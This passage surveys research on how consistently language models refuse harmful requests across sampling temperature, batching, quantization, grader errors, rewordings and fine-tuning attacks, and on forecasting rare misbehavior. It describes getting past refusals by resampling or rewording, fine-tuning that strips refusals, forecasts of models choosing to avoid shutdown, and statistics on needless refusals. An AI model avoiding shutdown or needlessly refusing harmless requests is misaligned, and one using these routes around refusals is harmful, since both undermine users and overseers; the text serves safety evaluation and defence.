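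The majority reply is also the wrong measure if the aim is to prevent harm. A model that complies with a dangerous request 20% of the time usually refuses, but someone who asks ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one compliant reply. Taking a majority vote over more replies would make the model look safer without changing this risk. Developers need to estimate the compliance rate, which can take many replies. Even if ten replies are all refusals, the true compliance rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

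Testing only at T = 0 (greedy decoding) avoids most of the randomness but doesn't show how often the model would refuse when sampled at higher temperatures. A model that refuses with probability 0.51 when sampled and one that refuses with probability 0.99 can both refuse every time at T = 0. *Position* (2025) lists greedy-only testing among the weaknesses of current safety evaluations.

### Keeping refusals at a high temperature

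Developers sometimes want a high temperature for variety, for example in fiction. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* tests a way to get that variety without losing refusals. Its experiments used seven models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 2,650 requests, about half of which the models should refuse. Three other models classified each reply as a refusal or not by majority vote.

For each request that a model refused under greedy decoding, the researchers drew ten replies at T = 2. On average, 91.9% of these replies were still coherent refusals. The lowest figure for any model and set of requests was 84.0%, for Qwen3.8-27B on WildJailbreak prompts.

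The remedy is a gate that checks the model's greedy reply before sampling:

1. The program generates up to three tokens greedily and checks after each one whether the text could still be the start of a known refusal.
2. If the text no longer matches any refusal on the list, the program discards it and samples a reply from the original prompt at the high temperature.
3. If all three tokens match, the program continues greedily and returns the finished refusal. It still switches to sampling if the text stops matching along the way.

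With the gate, the share of refusals kept at temperature 2 rose from 91.9% to 98.3%. The check is quick because most replies fail to match within a token or two. On requests the model didn't refuse under greedy decoding, the check added 2% to 4% to the typical response time.

The difference is larger over repeated attempts. The table shows, among requests the model refused under greedy decoding, the percentage that received at least one coherent non-refusal in ten replies.

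| Model | T = 1, no gate | T = 1, gate | T = 2, no gate | T = 2, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2 | 9.6 | 25.1 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9 | 4.3 | 20.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2 | 6.1 | 28.4 | 6.3 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5 | 4.0 | 20.3 | 4.7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9 | 4.8 | 38.2 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 1.5 | 15.6 | 2.0 |

Even at the ordinary setting of T = 1, up to a sixth of the refused requests got a non-refusal within ten tries. A non-refusal isn't always harmful, because some of these requests were harmless.

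Some harmful requests are much more likely than others to get a non-refusal. For Qwen2.5-7B at T = 2, 6.2% of replies to the harmful requests it refused under greedy decoding were coherent non-refusals. If every request had a 6.2% chance on each try, ten tries would produce at least one non-refusal for 47% of requests. The measured share was 25%, over a slightly broader set of requests. Calculating from the average rate therefore overstates how many requests are at risk over repeated tries and understates the risk for those most likely to get a non-refusal.

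Most of the gate's remaining failures come from refusals with unusual openings. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gate missed about a fifth of greedy refusals, usually because they changed the subject or objected to the request instead of declining outright. At T = 2, the model still refused these requests about four times out of five, so it lost only 4.3% of its refusals overall.

### What the gate leaves unchanged

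The gate adds no protection when the model's greedy reply would comply with a harmful request, because the program then samples as usual. The program discards the trial tokens before sampling, so the reply comes from exactly the same high-temperature distribution as it would without the gate. The gate switched to sampling for at least 98.1% of the requests that the models didn't refuse greedily.

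The gate also preserves needless refusals. Gemma-4-E4B answered 71.0% of the harmless JailbreakBench requests under greedy decoding and 76.6% at T = 2. Adding the gate at T = 2 lowered this to 68.5%, below the greedy rate, because the gate prevents most greedy refusals from becoming answers, while sampling can still turn greedy answers into refusals. Across all models and sets of requests, the gate lowered the answer rate on harmless requests by 0.2 to 8.1 percentage points and raised the refusal rate on harmful ones by 0.4 to 10.9 points.

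The wording of refusals can change a great deal while the decision stays the same. For Qwen2.5-7B, 76% of refusals of harmful requests began with a stock phrase at T = 1 and 51% did at T = 2, but the share of replies that were refusals fell only from about 96% to 93%. An entropy measurement would combine the change in wording with the change in decisions.

### Differences at temperature 0

Greedy decoding should give the same reply every time, but in Larsen's test Llama 3.1 8B produced five identical replies for only 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%. The likely cause is rounding. Computers round after each arithmetic step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which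 one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ.

These differences rarely change a refusal decision. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, ran the same prompts at T = 0 in batches of different sizes on three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Automatic labels changed in 0.51% of the safety comparisons and 0.14% of the comparisons on ordinary knowledge and reasoning. But when a reviewer read 63 of the suspected flips, only 17 were real changes in behavior. Most of the others were reworded refusals that the scoring program had misread. This correction lowers the rate to about 0.16%, although it relies on one person's judgment.

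In a larger comparison of 15 models, the automatic flip rate ranged from 0% to 2.39%. Safety decisions were no more likely to change than other answers. Batching changed 159 replies from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance, so it did not generally make models less safe. Models whose text changed more under batching also tended to have more refusal flips (correlation 0.91).

To test this explanation directly, Kadadekar reran 55 of the prompts whose labels had changed, first with standard software and then with a version that performs the arithmetic in the same order whatever the batch size. The standard software reproduced 22 flips, and the modified version produced none. Batch-dependent arithmetic therefore caused these flips, at least on the hardware and small models tested.

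### Compressed models

Developers often save memory by storing a model's weights with fewer bits, which is called quantization. This introduces rounding errors, but they are the same each time the model runs. A quantized model can therefore be perfectly consistent and still make different decisions from the original.

*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) tested nine models at combinations of three levels of precision and six temperatures from 0 to 1, using about 322,000 replies. Four-bit compression left the success rate of attacks unchanged or lower for seven of the nine models. The clearest harm was to SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest model, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. At T = 1, a measure of how often decisions changed reached 53.0% for vulnerable models, even where the average success rate of attacks moved only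 modestly. The combined effect of compression and high temperature was usually no worse than the sum of their separate effects.

Many individual decisions can change without moving the average if the changes cancel out. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) compared three small models with their 8-bit copies under greedy decoding, in a test where many replies were close to the line between refusing and complying. The label changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the overall rate of harmful replies moved by no more than 1.2 percentage points, which could be chance. Sampling and hardware can't explain the changed labels, because rerunning 100 prompts with the same weights gave identical text every time for the two models Kaya checked.

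Compressing a model to 4 bits can also change how often it refuses overall. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of a set of jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% after 4-bit compression. The compressed model also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. Kaya then replaced the rounding error with random errors of the same size, which had an average effect close to zero. Reversing the real error reversed the estimated effect. The shift therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding, which would explain why audits of different compressed models disagree. One audit that Kaya cites found that refusal changed by up to 57 points with some compression methods and by no more than 3 points with another.

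### Errors by the grader

The judge can also cause a change of label. Larsen checked whether the labels matched when all five greedy replies to a request were identical. They differed for 1 of 643 such requests with Llama 3.1 8B and for 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5 7B. At least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips at T = 0 were therefore errors by the judge. If the judge was equally inconsistent on Qwen's other requests, it could account for about 50 of the 81 flips. The judge ran at a temperature of 1, which probably made its labels less consistent.

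Even rare errors by the judge can create many apparent flips. If a model always refuses and the judge independently mislabels 1% of its replies, 18% of requests will have at least one wrong label among 20 replies. That is about the flip rate Larsen measured for the most consistent model. In practice, errors probably cluster on borderline replies and affect fewer requests, so the measured flips were not necessarily all false.

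The choice of judge also affects the measured flip rate. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B gave the same label to 89.1% of about 35,000 replies. When Larsen kept only the replies on which they agreed, the flip rate for the two models whose replies both had judged fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Some of the flips this removed may have been real variation, because many of the discarded replies were borderline.

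Judge errors and the extra label help explain why Larsen found flips on 7.8% of requests at T = 0 while Kadadekar's corrected rate was 0.16%. But Larsen also compared five replies per request and used only harmful requests, whereas Kadadekar compared pairs of runs and included questions about social bias, so subtracting one rate from the other doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the judge.

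Setting the grader's temperature to 0 reduces the variation in its verdicts but doesn't remove it. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined an open-source safety evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool didn't set a temperature for its grader, so the grader ran at the provider's default of 1. At that setting, the verdict on a borderline item could differ in up to about half of 20 identical runs. At a temperature of 0, one or two of seven borderline items still changed between passing and failing. Tamba chose these items because they were difficult, so the share of items that change would be much lower on an ordinary test.

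People also disagree about what counts as a refusal. For *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, three of the researchers labeled 50 replies by hand, and each pair agreed on 82% to 90% of them. The panel of models matched the researchers' majority label on 45 of the 50. The panel labeled the other five replies refusals, including one that declined to provide Sherlock Holmes's medical records, while most of the researchers did not.

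To separate these sources of variation, an evaluator can save every reply and grade each one several times to measure the judge's inconsistency. Repeating greedy decoding in different batches measures the effect of the hardware, and drawing many replies at the temperature users will get adds the effect of sampling. Evaluators have to rely on repeated grading when the grader's temperature can't be set, as with some newer Claude models.

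## Whether aligned behavior holds when the input changes

A model's replies to the same request vary for two reasons, because each reply is a random draw and because people word the request differently. Let p be the probability that the model refuses a given wording. If a refusal counts as 1 and anything else as 0, then

total variance = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

If p is the refusal rate for a given wording, the average of p(1 − p) measures how much replies to the same wording differ, and the variance of p measures how much the refusal rate differs between wordings.

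Suppose a request has four equally common wordings, which the model refuses with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 at T = 1. The other rows of the table follow from the two-way temperature formula in the previous section.

| Setting | Refusal probabilities | Variance between replies | Variance between wordings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 0.75, 0.67, 0.55, 0.45 | 0.226 | 0.013 | 0.239 |
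| T = 1 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.183 | 0.037 | 0.219 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.99, 0.94, 0.69, 0.31 | 0.123 | 0.073 | 0.196 |
| Greedy decoding | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.188 |

Greedy decoding removes all variation between replies to the same wording, but variation between wordings grows fivefold, so the total falls only slightly. A user who gets a refusal at T = 1 can send the same request again, but under greedy decoding the user has to reword it, and the fourth wording works every time. A safety test that used only one of the four wordings would have a 75% chance of finding that the model always refuses.

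This happens because the probability of refusal is above one half for some wordings and below it for others. If the probabilities were 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, greedy decoding would produce a refusal for all four wordings, and both kinds of variation would disappear.

Separating the two parts of the variance takes many replies to each wording. It can't be done with one reply per wording. With five, chance differences between replies would raise the measured variance between wordings from 0.037 to about 0.064 on average.

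### Consistency on easy tasks

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of variation in 18 recent models. The tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming, are easy for people. The test has 544 prompts, grouped into 136 families of four closely related ones, and each model answered every prompt six times.

The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. They averaged 86% when a model had to be right on all 16 tries in a family, which consists of four prompts tried four times each. If mistakes were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 right only 61% of the time, so the mistakes must cluster on particular prompts.

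The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had results similar to the greedy row of the table. It had a 97.9% chance of answering a prompt correctly at least once in four tries and a 97.5% chance of answering correctly all four times. Trying again almost never changed the outcome, so nearly all of its remaining inconsistency was between prompts. With less reasoning, it still had a 97.9% chance of answering correctly at least once, but its chance of answering correctly all four times fell to 90.7%. On average across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed every time and half from prompts that it failed only sometimes.

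Models from different developers often failed on the same version of a task. In one family of four prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt. That prompt produced 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three together produced 11 wrong answers.

These results mostly concern general reliability, not alignment. The researchers selected prompts that had made earlier models fail and used each provider's default sampling settings, so the test can't show what a narrower distribution would do. The finding on needless refusals does bear on aligned behavior. Claude Opus 5.5 needlessly refused 1.6% of the tries, and these refusals fell in only 4.4% of the families.

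### Rewording the request

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) applies a similar design to safety, using 370 harmful requests in five wordings each. It reports that testing only one standard wording makes safety look less dependent on phrasing than it is. Producing the rewordings is difficult because a safety-trained model may refuse to rephrase a harmful request or distort it. The researchers used machine translation and an open model with instructions that suppressed refusals, then checked that the rewordings kept the original intent.

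Rewording a question doesn't always shift models' average answers. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked models whether they would attend first to a living being or to an object. Across 262 reworded questions, four models showed no statistically reliable shift. But because the study compared averages, individual answers could have changed in opposite directions, as they did in the compressed models described earlier.

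Phrasing and format can also have separate effects. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) combined three phrasings with three answer formats, from free text to a forced choice, to study needless refusals. This kind of design lets researchers estimate how much of the variance between prompts comes from phrasing and how much from format.

Measured rates of harmful replies also depend on the instructions given to the judge that grades them. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that rewording those instructions without changing their meaning could shift a measured rate by more than 20 percentage points. Researchers who compare wordings of a request therefore have to keep the judge's instructions fixed. Even then, a difference in the measured rates may come from the effect of the request's wording on the judge instead of from the replies.

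### Whether narrower models generalize better

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) provides early evidence that narrower models might generalize better. It compared supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning against a reward model, and best-of-16 sampling, all based on LLaMA 7B. Some models were trained to summarize Reddit posts and tested on news articles. Others were trained to follow instructions and tested on unfamiliar ones, including instructions with several steps. GPT-4 judged the results.

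Reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and it greatly reduced the variety of responses to a single prompt. But the two results don't line up well enough to show that narrowing helped:

- On summarization, where the researchers measured the loss of variety, the switch to news articles hurt all three methods about equally.
- Reinforcement learning held up clearly better on the multi-step instructions, but initial checks of the instruction-following models found no meaningful differences in variety. The measures may not suit long responses.
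- Best-of-16 produced better summaries than reinforcement learning did, and its summaries of different posts were about as varied as those of the fine-tuned model.
- A stronger KL penalty lowered both performance and variety, so the two did not simply trade off.

A narrow model can also be fragile when the format changes. Karouzos and colleagues made the Olmo 3 Think models answer without written reasoning by supplying an empty reasoning section. The variety of the models' answers barely changed, but accuracy fell by 8% to 32% on six tasks with checkable answers. Part of this drop probably comes from losing the computation that reasoning provides rather than from the unfamiliar format.

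Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately built a model that would generalize badly. They taught Gemma 3 1B Instruct to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, Alice and Bob. Each question carried the label A or B. Alice answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, and Bob did the reverse. The model's policy was then approximately

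π(y|x) = w π_Alice(y|x) + (1 − w) π_Bob(y|x)

with w near 0.5. The researchers next applied reinforcement learning only to questions labeled A, with a reward for correct answers. The weight w rose to nearly 1, and accuracy on label A rose from 40% to 63%. On the same questions with label B, accuracy fell from 40% to zero. The model had not lost the ability to answer them, but it now almost always responded as Alice.

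Training on label B instead produced Bob and reversed the pattern of accuracy. Both trained models gave almost all their probability to one character, so the difference between them comes from which character gained probability. The researchers found the same pattern in three other models with up to 27 billion parameters. In a version with six labels, training on three of them made the model refuse questions with the other three. The researchers created the failure deliberately, so the experiment shows that training can have this effect but not how often it does in ordinary models.

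### A narrow default and the loss of steerability

A model's behavior should change with some changes in the input. It should refuse every wording of a dangerous request, but it should suggest a different recipe to a user who mentions being vegan. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) distinguish two ways training can narrow a model. In default collapse, the model's responses to neutral prompts concentrate on one perspective. In steerability loss, the model becomes worse at adopting another perspective when a user asks.

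Their experiments used everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one matching each end of a cultural-value scale such as collectivism to individualism. For each of six scales, they trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 toward each end. They kept all questions about work and family out of the training data.

With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all the test questions, including those on the new topics of work and family. With further training, however, they became worse at taking the other side when instructed to. In the failed cases, they gave the trained answer whichever side the prompt asked for. A weaker KL penalty made this problem worse under both RLHF and DPO. The models kept following such instructions for longer in free-form answers, but eventually became worse at it there too.

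In most of the failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. After Llama-3.1 was given extra training on only this task, both recognition and steerability rose from near zero to over 90%, and the model largely kept its default. So a model can have a narrow default and still follow instructions to take the other side. But the identification prompts closely resembled the steering prompts, so the extra training may have taught steering more directly than it seems.

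Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to keep the default from narrowing. The developer chooses a target mix q of perspectives, and training charges the model for departing from it. If κ is the coefficient of this charge and β is the coefficient of the ordinary KL penalty, the best policy expresses perspective s with probability proportional to

p_RLHF(s)^(β/(β+κ)) × q(s)^(κ/(β+κ))

where p_RLHF(s) is its probability under ordinary training. Suppose ordinary training would produce one perspective 99% of the time and the target is an even split. With κ = β, its share falls to 91%, and with κ = 9β it falls to 61%. The relative probabilities of responses within each perspective stay the same.

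In practice, the method compares the target with the mix of responses across many prompts. A model could therefore meet an even target by always taking one side on half of the prompts and always taking the other side on the rest. In preliminary tests on a Llama 3 8B model, the method moved the mix closer to its target. The researchers do not establish whether it also preserves steerability.

### Restoring refusals across chat templates

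The distillation experiments on harmless data showed that changing the chat template, another part of the input, can affect refusals. In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) simulated an attack that removed refusals, then used distillation to repair them. For the attack, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it on data for a useful skill, such as writing database queries, mixed with 1,500 harmful examples. The models then gave harmful answers to 60% to 65% of 700 test prompts.

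The repair uses two teachers. The student learns to match the original model's next-token probabilities on harmful prompts and the attacked model's on the useful task. Despite the title, the published algorithm trains on stored examples and never has the student generate its own responses.

When the researchers repaired and tested the database-query models in their native chat templates, harmful answers fell to between 2% and 11%, whichever template the attacker had used, and the models kept their new skill. The researchers then took a Llama model they had repaired in its native template and tested it in two others. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

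| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Minimal template | Native template | Custom template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.6 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Repair with two teachers | 19.7 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Four other repair methods | 22.3 to 42.3 | 3.1 to 30.9 | 0.6 to 5.9 |

The repaired model closely matches the original in all three templates, so the repair seems to have restored the original's weakness along with its refusals. In Guo and colleagues' measurements, the original Gemma model gave harmful answers to 2.4% of prompts in its native template and 49.9% in the custom one. This gives little support to their claim that the original models' tendency to refuse is largely independent of the template.

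A student can still improve on its teacher. After a repair in the custom template, Gemma gave harmful answers to only 9.3% of prompts in that template. The template used for the repair also mattered more than the amount of data. Against an attack in Llama's native template, a repair with 1,500 examples in the native template lowered the rate of harmful answers to 2.4%, while a repair with 6,500 examples in the minimal template left it at 26.0%.

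### Whether width itself is responsible

Almost none of these experiments vary only the width of the output distribution, because fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and a weaker KL penalty also change which responses are likely. The closest exception comes from Barzdukas and colleagues, who normally measured accuracy at temperature 0 but also ran preliminary tests at temperature 1. Before reinforcement learning, the model that mixed the characters Alice and Bob scored about 40% on label A at temperature 0 and 30% at temperature 1. They think temperature 0 magnified small imbalances between the two characters. This comparison measures accuracy in an artificial setup and doesn't test whether refusals survive rewording.

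The causal question is therefore open. The variance formula shows how sharpening would act if a single early choice settled whether the model refuses, but a real reply can switch between refusing and complying partway through. A direct test would sample many replies to each of many wordings from one model at several temperatures and report both parts of the variance. Comparing separately trained models would be harder, because *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* found surprisingly large differences in safety results after seemingly trivial changes to the training setup.

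### Rare behaviors at deployment scale

Tests cover only a tiny share of the inputs that a widely used model will receive. If one reply in a million is harmful on average, a test of 1,000 requests will almost certainly find no harmful replies, while 10 million requests will produce about ten.

The average also doesn't show how the risk is spread across requests. Every request might carry the same tiny risk, or one request in a million might produce harm every time. A test with one reply per request can't distinguish these cases, since both have the same total variance. But in the second case, anyone who finds the dangerous request can reuse and share it.

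Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the risk of the worst request in a large set by testing a much smaller set. For each test request, they estimate the elicitation probability, p, the chance that a reply shows the unwanted behavior. They convert the ten highest values to scores, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. They then extend the line to predict the highest probability in the larger set.

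On this line, −log p for the worst request shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the highest probability is one in a million among 100 requests and one in a thousand among 1,000. Then −log p has halved, from 13.8 to 6.9. If it keeps halving, the highest probability will be about 3% among 10,000 requests and 18% among 100,000.

The researchers tested this on older Claude models with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. In most tests, they measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which they could compute without sampling. They used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the settings they tried, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all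 the scores, underestimated it 72% of the time.

They also forecast misaligned choices, such as avoiding a shutdown, across up to 90,000 system prompts. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. These were multiple-choice questions, and a model may behave differently in open-ended situations.

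The method assumes that test requests and future user requests come from the same distribution, but attackers adapt and people find new uses for a model. It also relies on only ten values, so an unrepresentative test set can distort the forecast.

A forecast made at one temperature may not apply at another. By the two-way formula, sampling at T = 0.5 would reduce a one-in-a-thousand chance of compliance to about one in a million, but it would raise a 60% chance to 69%. Sharpening could therefore remove most of the small risks spread over many requests while making the model slightly more likely to comply with the most dangerous ones.

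Developers also need to know what a rare behavior looks like. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for generating realistic examples of a chosen behavior from a model that seldom shows it. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which samples responses until the behavior appears and then fine-tunes the model on the responses that show it. The rarer the behavior, the more samples this baseline needs before training can start.
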